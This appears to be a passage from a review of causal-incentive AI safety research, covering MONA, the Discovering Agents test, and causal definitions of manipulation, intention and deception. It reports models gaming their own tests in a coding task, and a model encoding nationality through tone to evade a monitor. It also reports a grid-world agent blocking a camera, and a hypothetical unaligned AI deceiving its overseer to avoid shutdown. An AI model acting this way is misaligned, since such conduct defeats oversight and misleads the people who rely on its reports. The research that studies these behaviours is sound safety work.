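Computing Z_ā is harder because it is a counterfactual. When effects unfold over more than one step, experiments alone cannot generally determine it, although a simulator can. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations: simulating a baseline policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or freezing Z at its current value. All three remove the incentive as long as the substituted value does not depend on the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues also show that several earlier proposals fit this scheme. For instance, judging the future by the current reward function amounts to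 treating the reward function as a delicate variable and freezing it at its current value.

The first experiment is a toy problem in which an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person aside and earns 10. When the person's position is the delicate variable and is frozen at "on the path", the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way. In a version where the agent acts at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident, then takes the short way because the path is clear. The method thus lets an agent respond to changes in the delicate variable without giving it a reason to cause them.

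The second experiment used an existing simulation in which small neural networks recommend articles to ten types of user. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaced the worst-performing networks with copies of the best, and the researchers changed it to compare networks using a path-specific score. Over 100 runs, users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

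The main drawback of the approach is that removing an agent's incentive to influence a variable does not prevent side effects on it, as with the recommender's changed objective. The method is safe only if the delicate variable is also stable, meaning that such side effects are unlikely to do harm. One bad example can show that a variable is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove that a variable is stable. Later researchers tried using path-specific objectives to prevent deception.

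### MONA: training language models one step at a time

To use a path-specific objective, designers must name the delicate variable in advance, but they may not know what a language-model agent could exploit during a long task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) therefore cuts a broader set of paths, namely all those from an action to the rewards of later steps. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired series of steps, none of which would be enough by itself.

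Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action a_i so as to maximise the immediate reward plus the expected later rewards:

r_i + E[r_{i+1} + r_{i+2} + ... + r_T]

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's approval:

r_i + approval_i

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, which the overseer must make without observing what the action leads to. The method splits each recorded attempt at a task into one-step attempts, adds the approval to each step's reward, and then runs an ordinary training algorithm. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only when the overseer can see why each step is useful.

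Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With easy tests, the code passes 95% of the time, and with thorough tests, 70%. An overseer rates the easy tests 0.3 and the thorough ones 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the rating counts for a tenth as much as the pass rate, as in MONA's coding experiment.

| Tests | Weighted rating | Pass rate | Ordinary training (both steps) | MONA (first step only) |
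|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Thorough | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, because they raise the reward for the code that follows. MONA favours thorough tests, and in the second step the model is trained to pass whatever tests it has written. Ordinary training would also favour thorough tests if the rating counted for more than half as much as the pass rate. To set that weight, the designers would need to know how much easy tests raise the later reward. MONA favours thorough tests as long as the rating has any weight above zero.

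CIDs have a small part in the MONA paper, which uses them to explain why its method should work but not in the training algorithm itself. Farquhar and colleagues draw one diagram for each training method and prove a theorem by applying the criterion for instrumental control incentives. Under ordinary training, an action can have such an incentive on every later state and reward. Under MONA it can have one only on the immediate result, its reward and the overseer's approval, because later rewards are no longer utility nodes for that action. The diagrams also show that an agent trained with MONA can still have an incentive to make a human overseer believe that its action will turn out well.

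#### The experiments

Two of the three main experiments trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on two-step tasks. In the coding task, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. A fixed copy of the same model acted as overseer and rated the tests for correctness and validity, but not for coverage. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement during training. They kept 500 of the 1,149 problems for evaluation and ran each method ten times.

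After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less training reward but did better on the separate tests. Its overseer, unlike the one in the worked example, did not prefer thorough tests, so removing the reward for easy tests was enough to produce the improvement.

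In the other language task, the model decided on invented loan applications. It first summarised each application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

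Over five runs, MONA reached roughly that limit and ordinary training exceeded it, although the monitor had little to penalise in either case. The ordinarily trained model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant, who was marked for rejection in the data, than for a Welsh one. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not. This kind of intervention defines a response incentive, though here it was applied to a trained policy instead of to every optimal one.

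It is less clear whether the monitor taught the model to hide nationality. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still used tone. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The third experiment tested longer tasks, but in a small grid world without a language model. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with a box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while MONA agents pushed in one box as intended. MONA also worked when training started from a policy that always blocked the camera. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to block the camera, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering the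 strategy.

The researchers also tried to study collusion between two language-model agents in repeated auctions. Even ordinary training did not produce stable collusion, so they could not test whether MONA prevents it.

#### When approval depends on results

Letting the overseer see how things turn out is a natural way to improve its judgement, but it can bring back reward hacking. In the loan task, the researchers passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for that copy's decision as approval. The model learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy. This happens because approval based on results restores a path in the diagram from the summary through the later decision to the agent's reward. To keep the path closed, the overseer has to judge whether a plan looks good without learning whether it worked.

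This limits what a MONA agent can achieve. The lost reward didn't matter in the two language tasks, because the researchers had designed them so that it came from behaviour they did not want. In other tasks, an agent might find a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. They prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval perfectly predicts the future rewards of optimal play, and that it does at least as well as an expert if the approval gives the expert's expected future rewards, but real overseers will fall short of both conditions. When the researchers made the approval less accurate in the grid world, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well, which also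 made them more likely to block the camera. In early 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for existing systems, and advised developers to improve their monitoring first.

MONA also does nothing to prevent reward hacking within a single step. A chat model can flatter its user in a single reply to get a better rating. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks either, since the agent may have picked up the tendency elsewhere in training.

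The language-model evidence comes only from two-step tasks, whereas agents in use may take hundreds of steps. Google DeepMind released the code for the grid-world experiment, so other researchers can repeat it. The language-model experiments are harder to repeat exactly because the training procedure included proprietary details that the team could not share.

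## 2022 to 2023: a causal test for what counts as an agent

In every diagram so far, the agent has a decision node because whoever drew the diagram included one. That is harmless when the agent is a person with a sprinkler. In a trained system made of several parts, it may be unclear which part makes decisions, if any does, and a wrong guess undermines the incentive analysis. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed identifying agents by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world.

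A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets this definition, because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues can miss this difference because it considers only what a system actually does. That proposal identifies agents by how far an objective function compresses the description of their behaviour.

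The paper's evidence consists of theorems and examples worked out by hand. It tests no trained system and does not discuss language models.

### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the utility U is 1 if the mouse gets it and 0 if not. A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability

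0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

The same calculation for other settings shows how the best choice depends on the ice and the cheese.

| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Cheese if the mouse goes left | Cheese if the mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

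A mechanised causal graph represents this dependence with an extra node for each variable, standing for the rule that sets that variable. If M_V is the rule for V, the mouse's graph has these arrows:

- between the variables: D → X → U
- from each rule to its variable: M_D → D, M_X → X, M_U → U
- between the rules: M_X → M_D, M_U → M_D

M_D is the mouse's policy, M_X is how slippery the ice is, and M_U is where the cheese tends to be. The arrows between the rules run from the consequences of the choice back to the policy. Modelers usually leave out such arrows because they assume that a system's mechanisms do not affect one another. Kenton and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the system includes an agent.

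Suppose the mouse plays many rounds and learns only from earlier ones. If the experimenter changes a rule by making the ice more slippery in every round, the mouse can learn about the change and adapt its policy. If the experimenter instead changes a variable by pushing the mouse to the left in a single round after it has finished learning, the policy stays the same. The test for agency relies on changes to rules, whereas a response incentive concerns changes made while the policy is fixed.

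### From experiments to a diagram

One of the test's two algorithms finds the arrows of the mechanised graph. For every pair of nodes, including rules, it holds all other nodes fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. Moving the cheese from mostly on the right to mostly on the left reverses the mouse's policy, so there is an arrow M_U → M_D. Making the ice slippery enough also reverses the policy, so there is an arrow M_X → M_D.

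These arrows do not yet distinguish what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The algorithm therefore labels some of them as terminal. An arrow M_W → M_V is terminal if it passes two checks:

- M_V can still respond to M_W after the experimenter changes the rules so that nothing depends on W any more. This shows that W matters for its own sake.
- M_V stops responding to M_W after the experimenter changes the rules so that nothing depends on V any more. This shows that V adapts because of its effects.

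The arrow from the cheese rule to the policy passes both checks. It passes the first because nothing depends on U, so the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. It passes the second because the mouse has no reason to respond if its position no longer depends on its choice. The arrow from the ice rule fails the first check, because the mouse stops responding to the ice if it is equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands.

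The other algorithm turns the labelled graph into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its rule, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its rule. Decisions and utilities joined by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance node, as expected.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true diagram under five assumptions:

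1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, directed paths from its own decisions to its own utilities join them all into a single group, and no two agents share a utility. One agent's decisions may still affect another's utility.
2. Every agent makes the best available choice in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the rules.
3. When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same fixed order.
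4. Only the rules for decisions have incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its parents in any way.

The proof reuses the copying construction from the completeness proof for instrumental control incentives, in which the best decision is 1. Reversing the utility rule makes the best decision 0, so the policy changes and the algorithm finds the terminal arrow. If the decision has no effects, all policies are equally good, and the third assumption prevents the agent from switching between them for no reason.

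Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find every decision but may also label other variables as decisions. These conditions are that the model includes the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and that the experimenter can change the rules in a way that alters the best policy and that the agent can learn about. In the abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted as *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, Kenton and colleagues note that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

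A third algorithm converts an influence diagram back into a mechanised graph, using d-separation to determine which rules are relevant to each policy. The translation loses no information if the first four assumptions hold, the fifth allows the necessary interventions, and only decisions have rules that respond to other rules. The last condition turned out to matter for an earlier safety analysis.

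### Diagrams drawn by hand

Kenton and colleagues re-examined the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. Under that proposal, the graphical criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. But if the developers trained the predictor on past clicks, a change in how people react to posts would change its predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph would then have a path from the rule for influenced opinions, through the rule for the utility, to the policy, so by their test the recommender is influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

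The original diagram is the same whether or not the predictions include this effect. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no rule except a policy depends on another rule. That condition may well fail for a language model trained on human ratings, because the model that predicts the ratings learns from how people react.

The test corrects a diagram of the actor-critic system that treats only the critic as an agent. That diagram seems reasonable, but it shows no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, and in 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the case as a reason to doubt incentive analysis. Let A be the actor's action, Q the critic's list of predicted rewards, and R the actual reward. The actor's utility is Q(A), the predicted reward for the action it chose, and the critic's is −(R − Q(A))². If the rule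 for the state changes while everything else is fixed, the critic's policy changes and the actor's does not. But the actor responds to the critic's policy, so the change affects the actor indirectly.

The test therefore finds two agents with different utilities. The single-agent criterion does not apply here, and Kenton and colleagues leave defining an incentive concept for such cases to future work. A coarser diagram that treats the system as one agent is also correct, and it shows the expected incentives on the state and the reward.

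The third correction concerns agents whose actions a supervisor may override. Langlois and Everitt drew the agent's policy as a decision node with an information arrow from the override rule, which could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the corrected diagram, each action is a decision, and the override rule affects the policy only through an arrow between rules.

The test also gives wrong answers when the first assumption fails. If a human and a robot share a utility, the test counts them as one agent. If an agent's utility depends on another agent's choice and not on its own, the test labels both its choice and its utility as chance nodes and so misses the agent. Such an agent might still do well by committing to a policy that the other agent responds to, but the assumptions exclude this possibility.

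In all of these examples, the modeller knew the parts and their objectives, and so could work out what each part would do if the rules changed. With a trained language model, someone would have to find out what it would do if the rules changed.

### Who adapts, the model or its training?

Suppose someone modifies a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will not adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The finished policy generally does not count, because it no longer changes once training ends.

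In the comments on Kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Tom Everitt extended this to spinal reflexes, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He contrasted this inherited agency with that of "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Richens and Everitt, whose 2024 theorem takes adaptation as a premise, later distinguished adapting by retraining from adapting by generalisation, where a system applies what it has already learned to a changed environment.

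This distinction matters for language models because developers freeze the weights but can still describe a change in the prompt. What follows goes beyond the 2022 paper by applying the definition to three stages of a language model's lifecycle.

During next-token training, a model's prediction affects only its own score, because the next token comes from an existing text. The prediction is therefore the decision, and the score is the utility. To test for agency, one would change the scoring rule, for example to reward unlikely tokens, and train again from the start. The new model would almost certainly make different predictions, so the training process would pass the test. This would show that the process adapts predictions to improve the score, but not whether the model aims to affect its readers. Once training ends, the frozen model would keep making the same predictions from the same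 input, even if its text began to affect readers differently.

In reinforcement learning, a model's outputs can change its environment, so an experimenter could vary the effects of those outputs as well as the reward. For example, a model that repairs software could be trained once where editing the tests can raise its score and once where those edits have no effect. If only the first model edits the tests, training reinforced those edits because they raised the score. This comparison also requires retraining, and it would reveal little about the finished model's goal, because the utility it identifies is the reward the developers wrote.

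The MONA experiments came close to such a test, because they compared models trained with and without the effect of later rewards on the first step. But the researchers were studying reward hacking and did not run the further checks that identify a terminal arrow. In their 2023 tutorial, Carey and colleagues sketched a mechanised graph for a network trained with human feedback but did not report an experiment on one.

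An experimenter can run the causal test without retraining the model by stating changed consequences in the prompt. Suppose an agent has to make a document available to customers, and has one command that publishes a file and another that stores it privately. The prompt states that the two commands have swapped effects on this system. If the model picks the command that normally stores files, it has responded to what its actions do. The experimenter should also change the task to keeping the document private, once with the swapped effects and once after stating that both commands do the same thing. A model that chooses commands for their effects should respond to the new task when the effects are swapped, but not when they are the same.

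In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues place language models high on a scale of adaptation because these models can learn some things from the prompt and many from humans during training. They suggest identifying a system's goal by the changes it adapts to. For example, a model that adjusts its answers to each user's political views might have the goal of pleasing the user or getting more reward.

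Even so, either result would be hard to interpret. If the result were positive, the model might just be following a familiar pattern of words, such as "X now means Y", so the experimenter would need to try several wordings and preferably include some trials in which the model discovers the change from the results of its commands. If the result were negative, the model might have misunderstood the prompt or disbelieved it.

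The definition also does not determine what counts as a language model's policy. The policy could be the whole function from inputs to outputs, which the weights fix. The prompt is part of the input to that function, so changing the prompt does not change the policy. The policy could instead be how the model responds to a task under a given set of stated rules. In that case, a prompt that changes the rules changes the policy, and the model can pass the test without retraining.

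A brief search found no published run of the full test on a language model at any of the three stages. Some experiments intervene on a different part of the process. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted an agent's second-choice action into its reasoning text and then forced a choice. Across 201 cases in which the inserted action differed from the one the agent eventually took, the agent always switched to the inserted action when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7. When that probability was at least 0.95, it switched 62.5% of the time. The reasoning text therefore strongly affects the choice, but the experiment did not change what the actions do, so it does not test whether the agent chooses them for their consequences.

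### Variables, costs and frames

The result of the test depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only correctness makes it the utility. Each answer is reasonable, since somebody did design the thermometer to give correct readings.

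Someone also has to decide what counts as a rule, or policy. Ryan Carey, a member of the working group, asked in the forum discussion whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. He thought the definition "serves to crystallise how hard it is to identify agents" more than it shows how to identify them. Everitt replied that repeated play gives a natural division. If a system repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and learns from the results, whatever stays the same within a round and changes between rounds is a rule.

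Roman Leventov, commenting on *Discovering Agents* on the forum LessWrong, objected that people and other reflective agents can change their policy in response to a single event, so their rules do not stay fixed within a round. The objection also applies to language-model agents, which can abandon an approach halfway through a task because of one error message. Leventov also argued that a rule nobody can intervene on exists only in the modeller's imagination.

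Even where interventions are possible, the test can require many of them. Kenton estimated that the number of checks grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. The algorithm as written also repeats each check for every combination of values of the other variables. If each of the six nodes in the mouse's graph had only two possible values, there would be 30 ordered pairs and 16 combinations for each, or up to 480 comparisons. For a language model, each new combination of rules that acts through training would need its own training run. Kenton suggested merging variables to reduce the number of checks. He expected that the test would still detect whether there is an agent, though not how many there are, but he had no results to support this.

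Everitt answered the practical objections by arguing that the experiment is useful even if nobody runs it, because being able to describe it makes arguments about agents precise. This is a fair defence of the definition, but he conceded that an algorithm to list all the agents in an environment is "not possible, at least not yet". The paper therefore clarifies what it means to ask whether a language model is an agent, but doesn't provide a practical way to find out.

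In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) turned the dependence on variables into a general claim about agency. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that each of these four properties depends on a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. Jonathan Richens is an author of both papers.

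A boundary around a learning program can include its random number generator and its whole neural network, or only the last few layers. Whether the system originates its actions depends on which causal variables one chooses, a point on which Abel and colleagues rely directly on the 2022 paper. Any behaviour fits some goal, since even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if every change of output counts as adaptation, but not if one regards the policy as a single fixed function. This last difficulty also arises with a language model's prompt.

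Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work. Parts of it are easy to confirm in the mouse example. If a model includes the mouse's choice but none of its effects, the test has no consequences to vary, so the model contains no agent. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about Mr Jones. If his sprinkler is broken, he has no agency in a model of his lawn, though he can still walk around his garden.

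The claim about goals is weaker against a test based on interventions. The broken thermostat keeps its setting when the experimenter changes its effects, which is evidence against the goal an observer might read into it. Interventions can rule out some descriptions within a frame, although researchers still have to choose the frame. The answer depends on that choice, but it is not a matter of taste, because researchers who agree on the variables, the boundary and the permitted changes should get the same result.

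It leaves open which frame to use. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, an idea they trace to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For a language-model agent, the boundary might enclose the weights alone, the weights with their prompt and tools, or the training process as well. Predicting what the agent will do after a change to its tools requires including the prompt, while predicting the effect of a new reward requires including the training process. MacDermott and colleagues add that adaptation comes in degrees, such as how quickly a system adapts and how much regret remains afterwards. From 2024, researchers developed graded measures of goal-directedness.

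## 2022 to 2024: defining manipulation, intention and deception, and testing language models for them

A causal influence diagram can show that a chat assistant may have an incentive to change what its user believes, but not that it manipulates or deceives anyone. Both words usually imply something about the assistant's reasons for acting, and between 2022 and 2024 researchers tried to define those reasons in causal terms as well. Most of their results are definitions, theorems and small worked games rather than experiments on trained systems.

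### Why an incentive is not yet manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, argue that an incentive to influence people is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with the incentive may never learn to act on it, for example if it has too little data or its training settles on a policy that is merely good enough. Manipulation can also arise without the incentive. Their extreme example is a network with random weights, which might by a remote chance behave as manipulatively as possible. Imitation is a more practical concern. A language model can learn manipulative phrasing from novels and web pages, even though next-token training does not reward it for any effect on a reader.

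Carroll and colleagues characterise manipulation by incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Without this condition, a recommender that showed a harmful post once while exploring at random could count as a manipulator. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they do not. Harm requires a judgement about which changes in a person are bad. A program that chooses maths exercises is meant to change what its students believe, so it would count as manipulative if the definition covered all intentional influence.

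They do not combine these elements into a single definition, and they note that researchers had no agreed way to measure intent and had not yet applied CIDs to language models. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's wording on "purposefully" manipulative techniques. On that reading, a system can have a purpose without reasoning as a human does, as long as its behaviour shows a systematic pattern.

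### Manipulating the people who give feedback

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already warned that a language agent might manipulate the people who rate it, or talk a human gatekeeper into giving it more freedom, such as internet access. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) considered settings where several AI systems learn their goals from several people. One system may then gain by manipulating a person it does not serve, because that person's feedback determines what another system will do.

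Ward's (2022) informal summary of the paper defines a manipulation incentive by two conditions. First, the agent has an incentive to influence another party's action, meaning that the action would have been different if the agent had followed some worse policy, no matter how the others responded. Second, the influence leaves the other party with lower utility. The definition applies at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

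In the paper's example, two teams, each consisting of a person and an AI assistant, make two types of vaccine. If N₁ and N₂ are the numbers made of each type, a person who gives weight θ to the first type values the result at

R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

Each assistant has to work out which type of vaccine its own person wants from what people say, and can make either 90 vaccines of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can also threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The other assistant's person does best to give in and withhold honest feedback, so their assistant never learns which type they want.

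Ward and colleagues propose that the assistants should assume people want similar things, with values of θ less than 1/18 apart. That figure follows from the payoffs. Fifty of each type are worth 50 whatever θ is, and 90 of the first type are worth 90θ, so making both types is better than making only the first if θ is below 5/9. Suppose the threatening assistant's person prefers the first type and the other person prefers the second. Their values of θ then lie on either side of 1/2, so the first person's θ must be below 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9. The assistant learns something useful about its own person by letting the other person speak honestly, so it no longer gains from the threat.

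Ward and colleagues did not train any system, and the assumption may be false. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah also objected that the benefit is temporary, because an assistant that has learned all it can about its own goal no longer benefits from the other person's honesty. Ward agreed that this was a problem and said he was not sure he endorsed the assumption, though he thought it was the right type of solution.

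The definition includes incentive and harm but not intent or covertness. The threat in the example is open, so Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion. The influence may also be only a side effect of the agent's best policy. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli faced the same difficulty in their work on deception.

### Deception as a side effect

In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), Ward, Toni and Belardinelli defined an incentive to deceive without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Agent S has an incentive to deceive a target T about a fact V if:

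1. S has an incentive to influence T's decision, and this incentive would disappear if T could observe V.
2. T decides differently from how it would decide if it observed V.

In one example, an AI system is either aligned with a person's preferences or not, with equal probability, and only the system observes which. It gains 10 utility if the person leaves it running and loses 10 if the person shuts it down, while helping people or not changes its utility by only 1 in either direction. An unaligned system therefore also helps people, so the person learns nothing about its type and leaves it on. A person who could observe the type would shut down an unaligned system, so an unaligned system has an incentive to deceive.

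The definition also covers a system that knows whether a diamond is in a vault and earns utility only for stating the location in coordinates too precise for its human operator to understand. The operator has to guess, but the system gains nothing from the confusion, so most people would call this a failure to communicate. Ward and colleagues suggested refining the definition to separate intentional deception from side effects, which required a definition of intention.

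### What it means to intend an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes intended outcomes from foreseen side effects by considering what an agent would do if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the insurance money anyway, so he intended to collect it. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

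Formally, let π be the policy that the agent follows and π′ an alternative that it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in circumstances ε if there is a set of variables Y, including O, and for each of them a set of circumstances W, with ε among those for O, such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y held at Y_π in circumstances W)

and no smaller choice of Y or W would satisfy the inequality. Y_π stands for the values that Y takes under π. The right-hand side is what the alternative would earn if it came with the outcomes that π brings about. If that is at least as good as π, those outcomes are the reason for choosing π.

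Y can contain several variables because an agent may have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if the gift achieved only one of these. Y contains all three outcomes. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it does not belong to Y because the inequality holds without it.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply the idea to a signalling game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. A potential attacker cannot see which, but does see whether the defender holds its position or retreats. The defender gets 2 if the attacker stays away, plus 1 for the action that suits its type, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one,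 and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium, the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. The payoffs give these utilities for the defender:

| Defender's policy | When strong | When weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest (retreat when weak) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the attacker were certain to spare a weak defender | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

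Bluffing earns the defender 2.9 on average, and honesty earns 2.8. If the attacker were certain to spare a weak defender, honesty would earn 3.0, so the inequality holds and the weak defender intends to prevent an attack. If the attacker were certain to spare only strong defenders, honesty would still earn 2.8, so the smallest W contains only the circumstances in which the defender is weak. That seems right, because a strong defender would do the same thing under either policy.

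Ward and colleagues prove that intention and instrumental control incentives have the same graphical criterion, a directed path from the decision through the outcome to a utility node. The two concepts still differ, because an incentive concerns what optimal policies stand to gain or lose through a variable, whereas intention concerns the reason for choosing one policy over another. They also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own model of the world, its decision actually causes that outcome.

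Whether an agent intends an outcome can therefore depend on which alternative policies are considered. The recommender with invented click rates earned 1.2 by showing polarising posts in both rounds. If its only alternative is to show neutral posts in both rounds, it does not intend to shift its user's opinions, because that alternative would earn only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 even if the opinions were certain to shift anyway. If it could also show a neutral post first and a polarising one second, that policy would earn 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 under the same guarantee, so the recommender does intend the shift. A language model has an enormous number of possible replies, so someone testing it has to choose which alternatives to consider.

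The inequality also requires the agent's utility function and its own picture of the world, neither of which is available for a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version. Let Γ(M) be the policy that the agent adopts in environment M. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y held at Y_π in circumstances W)

again for the smallest Y and W that work. Put simply, the agent changes its policy once the outcome is certain. They prove that the two definitions agree under two conditions. The agent must choose an optimal policy after every possible intervention, and it must prefer π to the alternative only when π earns strictly more.

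### Reading beliefs from behaviour

Ward, Toni and colleagues built deception on similar foundations in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They follow a standard account in philosophy, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one does not hold oneself. As Sahbane and colleagues restate the definitions, an agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Agent S then deceives agent T about φ if:

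1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

In the signalling game, let φ be "the defender is strong", and suppose that the defender is weak. The attacker holds back, as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. The attacker therefore believes φ, which is false. The defender does not believe φ and intends the attacker to hold back, so the defender deceives the attacker.

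The third condition holds for a slightly odd reason. The defender can see that it is weak, but it would defend even if it saw that it was strong. Its behaviour does not depend on its type, so by this test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The definition gives the right answer here, but a system that hides what it knows by always acting the same way will appear to have no belief on the matter.

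The third condition excludes honest mistakes. Suppose a customer asks a language-model agent whether a shop is open, and the agent wrongly says yes because the shop's website is out of date. The agent acted as though it had observed that the shop was open. If it would have said no after reading the correct hours, it believed its answer and so did not deceive the customer.

A speaker can deceive someone using only true statements. Carroll and colleagues mention someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real plane crashes. Let φ be the false proposition "this flight is dangerous". The passenger has a false belief if they stay at home but would have boarded had they observed that the flight was safe. The speaker does not believe φ if they would take the same flight, but would not had they observed that it was dangerous. And the speaker would have had no reason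 to mention the crashes if the passenger had been certain to stay at home anyway. All three conditions for deception then hold, although every statement was true. But a passenger who knows that the flight is safe and stays at home out of fear has no false belief by this test, so the speaker may have manipulated them without deceiving them.

The diamond example no longer counts as deception, because no path runs from the operator's guess to the system's utility and the system therefore cannot intend the guess.

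### Path-specific objectives and shielding

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to train an agent not to deceive. One is a path-specific objective, which removes the effect of the agent's action on the target's decision during training. The other, shielding, starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever the agent finds a better policy, the algorithm checks it in every possible circumstance and accepts it only if it never meets the definition of deception. The agents learned by a minimal form of reinforcement learning while the target's policy stayed fixed.

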